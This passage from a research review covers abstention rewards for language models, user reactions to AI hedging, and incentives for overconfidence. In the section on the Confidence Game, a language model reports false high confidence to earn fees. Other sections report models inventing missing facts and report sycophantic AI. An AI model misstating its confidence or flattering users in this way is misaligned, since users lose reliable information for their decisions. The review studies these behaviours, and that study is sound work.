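| None (prompt only) | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
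| *R-Tuning* variant | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-outcome reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention, as the theory predicts, but it also produced the most right answers. Per 100 questions, switching to the three-outcome reward gave 10 fewer right answers and 58 fewer wrong ones for Qwen, and 6 fewer right and 43 fewer wrong for Llama. Roughly one in seven or eight of the lost answers was therefore right, which is a good trade if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. With the three-outcome reward, Qwen made about as many errors as the *R-Tuning* variant but gave nearly twice as many right answers.

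The losses were heavier on difficult questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, Qwen's accuracy fell from 7.9% before training to 3.6% after, and it declined to answer 91% of the questions. When the models had retrieved documents to read, the three-outcome reward could also improve accuracy. On CRAG, Llama's error rate fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, while its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The right-or-wrong reward still did better on accuracy alone, at 60.3%.

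### How much should "I don't know" earn?

If a model is rewarded 1 for a right answer, −1 for an error and a for an abstention, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a with Llama on CRAG. As a rose from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5, errors fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and the share of questions declined rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%. They concluded that 0 was best, but the score they used to compare the models also gives 0 for an abstention. If an abstention were worth half a point to users, the model trained with a = 0.5 would score slightly higher than the one trained with a = 0, at 0.52 against 0.49.

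*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, January 2026) varied *a* over a similar range with two smaller models. It used medical exam questions with four options and added "I don't know" as a fifth.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even chance | Granite 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
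| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, neither model ever abstained. A blind guess among four options also averages −0.5, so abstaining had no advantage over guessing. With the highest reward, 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, although before training it had answered 47% correctly without the option to abstain. It lost little reward by doing so. The answers it gave in the row above, where it still answered selectively, would have averaged 0.43 under the −1 and +1 scoring, only slightly more than the 0.3 for abstaining. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of less than ten points may be noise.

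The method failed at first on open-ended mathematics. Only 0.03% of Granite's answers were "I don't know", so the reward had almost nothing to reinforce, and after training the model never abstained. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a = −0.5, it abstained on 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%. In a variant that began with refusals on the questions Granite had got wrong, a neutral reward of 0 resulted in the model abstaining on 96% of the problems and solving only 2%.

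Bottman and Oblomkov's *Honesty Is a Race* (November 2026) helps explain such collapses. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for errors. When the model answered, it was right 70.1% of the time, so answering scores more on average than abstaining only if the penalty is below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3 points. With a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, both runs collapsed, meaning that the model answered no more than a fifth of the test problems.

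An ideal model would still answer the problems it was more than 90% likely to solve. But a training step on one problem also changes the model's behaviour on others. Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis represents this spillover by its average size, so pressure to abstain on hard problems can spread to easy ones. The model kept answering at a penalty of 3, probably because training can improve its success rate before it stops attempting problems. They recommend starting with rewards that favour attempts and making them stricter once the model has improved, though they tested this order only on logic problems.

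Other methods adjust the reward automatically. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a search agent receives a larger reward for declining questions it rarely answers correctly. The reward for declining falls, and can approach −1, if the agent declines more often than its estimated ability warrants, and rises if it declines too rarely.

### Reasoning models and questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. The questions involved missing information, false premises, unknown answers, outdated facts or matters of opinion. The researchers counted a caveat or a request for clarification as abstention. They used a language model to classify the replies, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked.

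Training models to reason reduced how often they abstained on these questions by an average of 24%. That average comes from only two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, each compared with the ordinary assistant it was built on. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are strongest. Giving the reasoning models more thinking tokens raised their accuracy but left abstention the same or made it worse. More reasoning had mixed effects on OpenAI's o1.

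Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the Tülu 3 models at successive stages of post-training. SFT and direct preference optimisation (DPO) improved abstention on most kinds of question, but abstention fell sharply during SFT when the question lacked context. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then made abstention worse. Reasoning models often noted the uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing facts. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both reasoning models and ordinary assistants.

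Newer work broadly confirms the decline. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of reasoning models and assistants. The assistants did better on questions that called for abstention than on answerable ones, a result driven by four of the pairs, while the reasoning models did worse. The reasoning models had usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) describes a related result from Yin and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on mathematics, without any tools, made models more likely to call unavailable tools.

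The damage is largely repairable, at least in small models. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models with up to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Their reward was

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,c - 0.5\,e,$$

where c is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention, and e is the share of the reasoning that comes after the model first notes that something is missing. If a model notes the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then abstains, it earns 0.625. If it stops at sentence 10, it earns 1. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 percentage points on average (the abstract gives 14.7%), and accuracy on answerable ones fell by 3 points. A plain reward for correct outcomes also improved abstention and cost only 2 points, so much of the repair probably came from including unanswerable questions in the training.

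Rewarding a model for declining unanswerable questions doesn't necessarily teach it to admit ignorance. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a reward of 0.3 for declining an unanswerable question and 1 if the model also identifies what is missing. On answerable questions, a right answer gets 1, a wrong answer gets 0 and "I don't know" gets −1. This discourages needless refusals, but it also means that even a wild guess scores higher than "I don't know".

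### Can a model detect its own ignorance?

*Incentives or Ontology?* argues that rewards can't fix hallucination because a language model can't tell what it doesn't know. A transformer, the neural network behind these models, has to produce a next token whether or not it has learned the relevant fact. A low probability shows that similar text was rare, not that the model doesn't know the fact. On this view, "I don't know" is another phrase the model has learned to produce in certain contexts, and a reward can make it more common but can't tie it to gaps in the model's knowledge.

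The supporting evidence comes from a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each answer against a structured database and blocks those it can't confirm. In tests on American rivers and on philosophers, it let no false answers through. This shows that an outside check can work, but not that one is necessary, because a database that already contains the answers would catch errors regardless of how well the language model could detect them itself.

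The results of abstention training are direct evidence against the claim that the reward only makes "I don't know" more common. If that were all it did, right and wrong answers would fall in the same proportion. On HotpotQA, which was not used in training, the share of questions that Wei and colleagues' Llama model attempted fell from 88% to 52%. Random abstention would have cut its right answers from 34% of all questions to about 20%. Right answers fell only to 33.2%, while wrong answers fell from 53.9% to 18.9%. Something in the question or in the model's processing of it must have indicated which answers were likely to be wrong.

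Researchers have also looked for such signals inside models. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 questions with known answers to find the average difference between a model's internal states for right and wrong answers. Measuring new answers along that direction separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the answers' token probabilities. A direction found with science questions did not work on questions about common misconceptions, so it does not track correctness in general. The paper is also listed under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which points to the opposite conclusion, so the paper is weak evidence for such a signal.

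In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude has a circuit that leads to "can't answer" and is active by default. Internal features that respond to familiar names switch it off. If a name is familiar but the model has learned little about the person, the circuit may still switch off, and the model then invents an answer. This mechanism would give a model a partial check on its knowledge, because it tests only whether a name is familiar.

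Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer or abstain in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the first word of a reply, they compared the model's highest score for a word that would begin an abstention with its highest score for any other word. In 97.6% of cases, the higher of the two scores predicted whether the model would abstain. The gap between the scores also separated answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

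To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. The components that mattered, a median of 5%, were those whose gates resisted pressure to open or close. Components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold reduced unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

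A small classifier that read the circuit's activity and made the decision itself was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the model's own preference, and needless abstentions fell to 12.7%. A classifier that read the same number of randomly chosen components was right only about 69% of the time. The models therefore contained usable information that their replies did not reflect.

Two further results suggest that training mostly changes whether a model acts on such information. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) used one unanswerable arithmetic problem to train Qwen3 reasoning models to imitate copies of themselves that had instructions to abstain. Ten updates improved abstention on seven benchmarks, including history and graduate-level science. One problem is unlikely to have taught the models to recognise missing information in all these subjects, so they could probably do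 so already. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register when a problem cannot be solved but often fail to say so.

Bottman and Oblomkov observed the reverse change. In their logic task, training with a poorly chosen reward led models to claim that statements followed from the given facts when they didn't. A simple classifier fitted to each model's internal states before this training could still separate the true claims from the false ones afterwards, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99.

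Rewards can therefore help, but a weaker objection remains. Much of the internal evidence, including all of Nguyen and colleagues' study, concerns questions that can't be answered. A model can recognise these from the question itself, which is only weak evidence that it can tell a true memory from a false one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, an error built from familiar associations could produce internal states much like those behind a correct answer.

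The mathematics doesn't settle whether a model can be trained to say that it doesn't know. Ravikumar discusses a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues showing that a system that always answers, and reasons consistently across rewordings of a problem, must hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problems. Under the theorem, a system can avoid this by giving a form of "I don't know", but Ravikumar cautions that ordinary abstention training doesn't supply the function this requires and that current models don't meet the theorem's assumption of consistency.

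Even after the three-outcome training, about 40% of the answers that Wei and colleagues' Llama model gave from memory were wrong. An outside source could catch many of these errors, but the Licensing Oracle's perfect record depends on someone having already put the relevant facts in its database.

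## How do people respond when an AI expresses uncertainty?

In most experiments, people trust an AI system's answer a little less, and follow it less often, when the system expresses doubt. This protects them when the answer is wrong. Researchers have rarely let people choose between a confident system and one that admits doubt, so it is much less clear that they would choose the confident one.

People can reward a confident answer by liking it more, trusting it more, relying on it when they make a decision, or choosing the system that gave it over another. These reactions don't always go together, since someone can enjoy a chatbot's manner and still check everything it writes. The raters whose choices train reward models slightly disfavour hedged answers, but they only compare texts and never have to act on them. Choice between systems matters most for the commercial argument, but there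 is less evidence about it than about the other reactions.

### Hedges and reliance

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of hedges on 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople can't answer unaided, using any resource they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

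In one group, a random half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but I would guess". In another, the hedges were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The table gives averages estimated from the researchers' statistical models, with ratings on a 1-to-5 scale.

| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
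| Participant gave the AI's answer | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Participant was right | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Right, when the AI was right | 89% | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 33% | 48% | 40% | 65% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Desire to use the AI | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by six percentage points and raised participants' accuracy by nine. Both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges moved both measures in the same direction, but not significantly. The gains in accuracy came from questions the AI got wrong. Participants without any AI still did best. They used an internet search for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged answers.

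The hedges were random, so participants couldn't use them to identify wrong answers. They helped because participants agreed with the system far more often than its accuracy justified. Within the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy by three or four points when the AI was right and raised it by about eight when the AI was wrong. On these rough estimates, random hedges would do more harm than good once a system was right more than about 70% of the time. Current assistants exceed that on many everyday questions, so their hedges would have to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones to be useful.

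The last two rows of the table show that hedges hardly affected how trustworthy people thought the system was, but first-person hedges significantly lowered their desire to use it. One participant complained that it was "very non-committal". This supports the commercial hypothesis fairly directly, since the version that led to the most correct answers was also the one people least wanted to use. But impersonal hedges caused no such drop, and this system hedged half of its answers whether or not they were right. A calibrated system with few errors would hedge much less often.

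### What users read into an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge whether a model's answers are right from its text alone. In the first experiment, 122 participants each judged 40 answers, reading the model's ordinary explanation and estimating the chance that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions, and from a small version of GPT-4o for trivia questions.

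The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in those probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy, though the choice of questions probably exaggerated this. The researchers had spread the questions across levels of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and participants may reasonably have expected better.

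A second experiment, with 179 other people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were least confident in the answers after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure" and most confident after "I am sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest contained only the answer and a phrase about certainty. The extra text did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest, a difference too small to be reliable. A developer could therefore make answers more convincing by lengthening them, even if the hedges stayed the same.

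Steyvers and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated assistant from existing data, without having participants use one. They set two thresholds on the model's internal confidence and kept only the ratings for which the wording fitted, such as "I am not sure" below the lower threshold. With this selection, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

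Although matched wording improved participants' estimates, it did not change the accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They had little knowledge of their own to rely on. They gave the model's answer in 82% of cases, and when they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's rejected answers were right 39% of the time. A warning is more useful to people who can look for a better answer. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the internet, and those who saw first-person hedges reported doing so for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

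In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people in the US rated factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0% to 100%, before and after reading an AI response. Each participant saw all six combinations of detail and confidence. Detailed responses with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also moved people towards the AI's position, but led fewer of them to switch sides. Participants moved away from the AI's position more often when it expressed low confidence, and in many of these cases they had misread which side it was on.

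People can also misread confidence expressed as a number. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight regular users of AI, aged 16 to 29, about percentages such as "85% confidence". Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. Several switched between meanings during their interview. Even a perfectly calibrated percentage would mislead a reader who didn't take it as the chance that the answer was right.

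### Trust before and after the truth comes out

Warren and colleagues also ran the largest experiment on the subject, with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Much of the team worked at Meta at the time. Each participant studied one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, including one that recommended watering the plant every day.

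Participants saw the chatbot's answer with one of these cues beneath or within it: a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, or source icons combined with confident or doubtful wording. A control group saw no cue. Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

Before they learned which answers were correct, participants rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence signal at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those with a low-confidence signal at 3.62. They also rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62, so a high-confidence signal raised an answer's perceived accuracy about as much as being correct did. Trust and overall impressions varied slightly with the type of indicator. Trust was about 0.13 standard deviations higher with plain labels than with percentages.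 The indicators often did no better than the control condition, which had no indicator.

These differences between indicators disappeared once people knew whether the answer was right. They then trusted a chatbot that had been right far more than one that had been wrong, by 1.9 standard deviations. Among participants who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points after a correct answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one.

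On average, trust also fell further among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41 points). Warren and colleagues conclude that developers may do better to err on the side of caution. However, people shown high confidence tended to start with more trust, so the larger fall may only mean that they lost this extra trust. It doesn't establish that people end up trusting a chatbot less when it was confidently wrong than when it was hesitantly wrong.

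How much this matters commercially depends on how often users discover mistakes. A confident tone brings a small but lasting advantage if they never find out, but accuracy matters far more than tone if they do. In a survey of 1,000 American users by the same team, 81% said they had received false or inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days, though 27% said it happened rarely. These figures include only the errors users noticed.

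The experiment may also understate the effect of indicators, because participants looked at a single screenshot and had no decision to make. Warren and colleagues asked them how likely they were to use or recommend the chatbot, which is more relevant to whether people would choose it, but don't report the answers in their main results.

### When an answer is always available

An assistant that always answers may also change how willing its users are to admit ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could get advice from an AI model. The researchers chose the questions and a weak model so that this advice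 was almost always wrong.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. As with Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 1, a guess pays on average only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Participants | No money at stake: without AI | With AI | Money at stake: without AI | With AI |
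|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments, participants had to request the advice. In the last, it appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, and the effect was just as large. Money made people a little more cautious in the last two experiments, but those with AI advice still declined far less often than those without it.

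Participants with access to AI advice were also wrong more often and more confident. In experiment 2, without money at stake, their accuracy fell from 28% to 10%, while their average confidence rose from 30 to 76. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI advice lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to answer. A simpler possibility is that participants kept the same threshold but trusted the advice too much, which is understandable if AI had usually been right for them before. If the confidence ratings are read as percentages, someone who is 76% sure should answer under the 50% rule even without a lower threshold.

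None of these experiments varied how confident the advice sounded, so it is unknown whether people would have been more willing to decline if the AI had hedged or replied "I don't know".

A chatbot's manner can also increase reliance without any claim of certainty. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that a warm tone made users more likely to agree with incorrect answers. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on the person, as some always checked and others never did. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that a team at Penn State and the University of Georgia found that people put more trust in more conversational chatbots, even when the information was badly wrong. Tools for verifying the answers made users more sceptical.

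### Do users like well-matched uncertainty?

Some evidence suggests that people prefer a system that expresses uncertainty appropriately. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which appropriately expressed uncertainty led to more trust, greater satisfaction and better performance than wording that conveyed too little or too much confidence. As Wu and colleagues summarize it, the experiment compared levels of expressed uncertainty, so it supports moderate wording more directly than wording matched to the accuracy of each answer.

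Kim and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Radensky and colleagues that tested matching more closely, using a conversational music recommender. Accurate confidence signals increased trust the most, without encouraging people to rely on the system too much. The stakes were low, though, since a poor music recommendation wastes a few minutes at most.

Warnings need not make people dislike good answers. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) showed 419 people genuine text and text with minor or major hallucinations, and warned some of them that language models can hallucinate. The warning lowered the perceived accuracy of both kinds of hallucination but had no significant effect on that of the genuine text. It increased dislikes and hardly changed likes or shares. The warning was a general notice about AI, so the study shows little about how people would react to a chatbot that expressed doubt in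 its own replies.

People also say they want to know when an AI is uncertain. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-playing and games. Yet asking the AI for a confidence rating was among their least common ways of checking its answers. The interviewees said that low confidence in a correct answer would be confusing but acceptable, whereas high confidence in a wrong one would seriously damage their trust. One said, "I would probably not use AI again." However, they were responding to imagined situations, and people are often poor at predicting their own behaviour.

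### Choosing one system over another

The clearest recent experiment on which AI people choose concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to affirm what users already think. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice. Each person then discussed it briefly with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o: one that affirmed the user's views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which version they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

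Agreeing with a user is different from sounding confident, since a chatbot can contradict someone with complete certainty or agree hesitantly. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three versions of the chatbot the same instructions on tone and varied only how each one treated the user's views. People who chose the sycophantic version were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose the other versions to say it gave the most useful advice.

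Certainty played some part in a related experiment with 391 people, in which the sycophantic version scored higher than the neutral one for providing confidence and clarity about what to do next. But in a three-week study with 1,364 people, those who used the sycophantic version felt no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one. A growing preference for the AI's advice was linked to feeling understood, not to greater certainty.

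The 54.6% therefore shows that people may choose a system for reasons other than the quality of its answers. This makes the commercial hypothesis more plausible, but it doesn't show that people would choose a confident system over a calibrated one. Personal dilemmas also rarely have an answer that can turn out to be wrong, so the participants had little chance to regret their choice.

In the three-week study, about 16% of the participants assigned to an AI did not complete all the sessions, and this rate did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. But these participants were assigned to one version and paid to finish, whereas dissatisfied users of a commercial chatbot can quickly switch to a competitor's.

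### What is still missing

None of these experiments measured whether hedging makes real users leave. Most lasted a single session and used hedges or labels that the researchers had assigned without regard to accuracy, so participants had no chance to learn that a system's hedges can signal likely errors. Learning this could take weeks of use. In that time, a well-calibrated assistant might regain any appeal it lost at first, or it might continue to annoy people.

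To test directly whether hedging drives users away, researchers could give regular users versions of the same assistant that differ only in how they express doubt, then record who keeps using it, cancels a subscription or moves to a competitor. They would need at least three versions: one that rarely hedges, one that hedges when it is likely to be wrong, and one that hedges just as often but at random. Without the third, they couldn't tell whether users disliked all hedges or only uninformative ones. The closest evidence so far that hedging drives users away is a drop of a third of a point, on a five-point scale, in how much people said they wanted to use a fictional search engine.

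## Why might competition push developers towards confident answers?

The commercial argument is that people prefer an assistant that sounds confident, can't easily check whether its answers are right, and can switch to a rival in seconds. A developer whose model expresses uncertainty when its rivals' models don't will therefore lose customers and get little credit for honesty. Every developer could release an overconfident model even if they all sincerely wanted calibrated ones.

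The conclusion weakens if any step fails. Hedging doesn't drive users away if they don't mind it, and well-placed hedges become a selling point if users can see which assistant deserves their trust. The last step also assumes that the developer acts alone. If all developers made their models hedge at the same time, dissatisfied users would have no confident rival to switch to, so the argument implies that developers would resist a common standard much less than going first.

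### Xing's version

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield applied this argument to Kalai and colleagues' proposals in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (September 2025). Xing expects that if ChatGPT replied "I don't know" to 30% of questions, users accustomed to getting an answer to almost everything would quickly leave. On this view, better benchmarks would not be enough, because customers would still abandon the models that did well on them.

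Xing also argues that it costs more to have a model estimate its own uncertainty, because considering several possible answers takes more computing than producing one. The extra expense could be prohibitive for a free or cheap service that handles millions of questions a day.

The 30% figure is only an illustration. How often a calibrated assistant would decline depends on what people ask and how sure they need to be. GPT-5-mini declined more than half of the questions in SimpleQA, but those are all short factual questions, so the result is weak evidence of how often an assistant would decline requests to edit a letter or plan a meal. An assistant can also give its best guess with a hedge, which users may mind less than a refusal.

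The cost argument applies mainly to methods that sample 16 or 50 answers to every question. Models already compute token probabilities as they write an answer. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model gave fairly well-calibrated confidence estimates in the same response as its answers, even without a written analysis of its uncertainty. Cost therefore does not explain overconfidence on short questions well, though it may matter more for long answers with many claims.

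Xing exempts high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis, where the harm from a mistake far outweighs the expense of the extra computing. The prediction is about consumer chatbots, where errors often do little harm and users may never notice them.

### An agent paid by the task

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models part of the argument mathematically. A user has a series of tasks and can do each one personally or pay an AI agent to do it. The agent knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. It collects its fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not it succeeds. The user must delegate a task to find out whether the agent can do it.

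Some agents always report honestly, while others report whatever earns them the most in fees. The user doesn't know which kind of agent they are dealing with or how capable it is.

Suppose a completed task is worth 10 to the user, doing it personally takes effort worth 6, and the agent charges 2. Doing the task personally leaves the user with 4. Delegating leaves 10p − 2 on average, where p is the agent's chance of success, so delegating is better only if p is above 0.6. In general, with task value r, effort e and fee c, the threshold is

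$$p^* = 1 - \frac{e-c}{r}.$$

Suppose 30% of tasks are easy for the agent, with a 90% chance of success, and the rest are hard, with a 30% chance. The user wants to delegate only the easy ones. An honest agent lets the user do this by reporting high confidence on easy tasks and low confidence on hard ones. The user then gets 7 instead of 4 on each easy task, a gain of 0.9 per task when averaged over all tasks.

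A strategic agent in a one-off encounter reports high confidence every time. Let h be the share of agents that are honest. High reports then come from all the easy tasks, which are 30% of the total, and from bluffs on hard tasks, which are 0.7(1 − h) of the total. Because the threshold of 0.6 is exactly halfway between 0.3 and 0.9, a high report is worth heeding only if bluffs are no more common than easy tasks:

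$$0.7\,(1-h) \le 0.3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h \ge \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 57\%.$$

If fewer than 57% of agents are honest, users do better to ignore high reports and do every task themselves. Honest agents then lose their business too because others bluff. Above 57%, delegation still pays off, but the user loses 3 on each bluff. With 80% honest agents, the average gain per task falls from 0.9 to 0.48.

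### Why honesty unravels

The user meets the agent again, so a strategic agent also has to consider its reputation. Arghal and colleagues analyse two rounds, with the second representing all future business. They prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour).

If the user expected every agent to be honest, they would take a high report to mean that the task was easy. Easy tasks sometimes fail, so the user would blame a failure on bad luck rather than dishonesty. A strategic agent could therefore give a high report on a hard task, collect the fee and keep the user's trust even if it failed.

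Reputation restrains strategic agents once the user expects them to bluff, but unevenly. Suppose the user believes that all strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the first round. With the numbers above and agents of equal ability, Bayes' rule gives the following results.

| Share of agents the user believes honest | After a high report and a success | After a high report and a failure |
|---|---|---|
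| 57% to 70% | trust is lost | trust is lost |
| 70% to 96% | trust survives | trust is lost |
| above 96% | trust survives | trust survives |

In the first row, even a success can destroy trust in the agent, because bluffers send high reports much more often than honest agents do. In the middle row, a bluff on a hard task has a 70% chance of failing and costing the agent its next fee. The agent always bluffs if the current fee matters to it more than 70% as much as the next one, and otherwise bluffs only some of the time. In the last row, the agent's excellent reputation lets it bluff freely.

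A longer relationship would probably restrain bluffing more than two rounds can. In this example, tasks succeed 90% of the time when an honest agent reports high confidence, but only 48% when a constant bluffer does. A user who kept count over 20 or 30 delegated tasks would usually notice the difference.

Charging only for successful tasks would not remove the incentive to bluff. Bluffing on a hard task would still earn 0.6 on average, while honestly reporting low confidence would earn nothing. The agent has to lose something when it fails, much as a test has to penalise wrong answers to discourage guessing.

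### A language model plays the game

Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI, play the agent. They told it whether its chance of success on a task was 85% or 15%, and asked which figure it would report. They varied how honest and able the user believed it to be, and how much the current fee counted. The model made about 4,000 reports.

The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of those it would probably complete. Because it had been given its true chances of success, errors in estimating its own ability can't explain the bluffs. It bluffed 72% of the time in cases where the equilibrium was to bluff every time, partly because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

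The researchers calculated that, because of this behaviour, a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of the gains that honest reports would have brought. A more suspicious user could recover less than a third of that loss, because most of it came from information the reports no longer contained. More able agents would do less damage, but even if every agent were strategic and of the more able type, which finds 80% of tasks easy, the user would still lose 36% of the gains.

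The prompt told the model that it was "strategic" and should maximise its payoff. The 56% therefore reflects how a model behaves when told to pursue fees, and doesn't show whether commercial training would teach it to do so. Different prompts produced bluffing rates from 62% to 86% and losses of up to 85%. A calculation took the place of a human user, and the researchers assumed, without testing, that strategic agents always bluff in the second round.

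In a further test, Arghal and colleagues had the model answer multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimate its chance of being right. They asked each question once plainly and once as part of the game. Average confidence rose from 82% to 86% in the game, while accuracy fell from 73% to 67%, for reasons they could not identify. Confidence also became less informative, because it was only 14 percentage points higher on right answers than on wrong ones in the game, compared with 29 points when the model answered plainly.

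The game has one agent and no rival firms, so it can't show how competition affects confidence. It isolates a different part of the commercial argument, which is that a seller paid for being used gains from overstating its confidence, even if it is a monopolist.

### Living up to the advertising

Developers also advertise their models' best results. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) describes a company that wants its model to seem as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the advertised ones, because it competes for users, who choose the assistant they believe is best.

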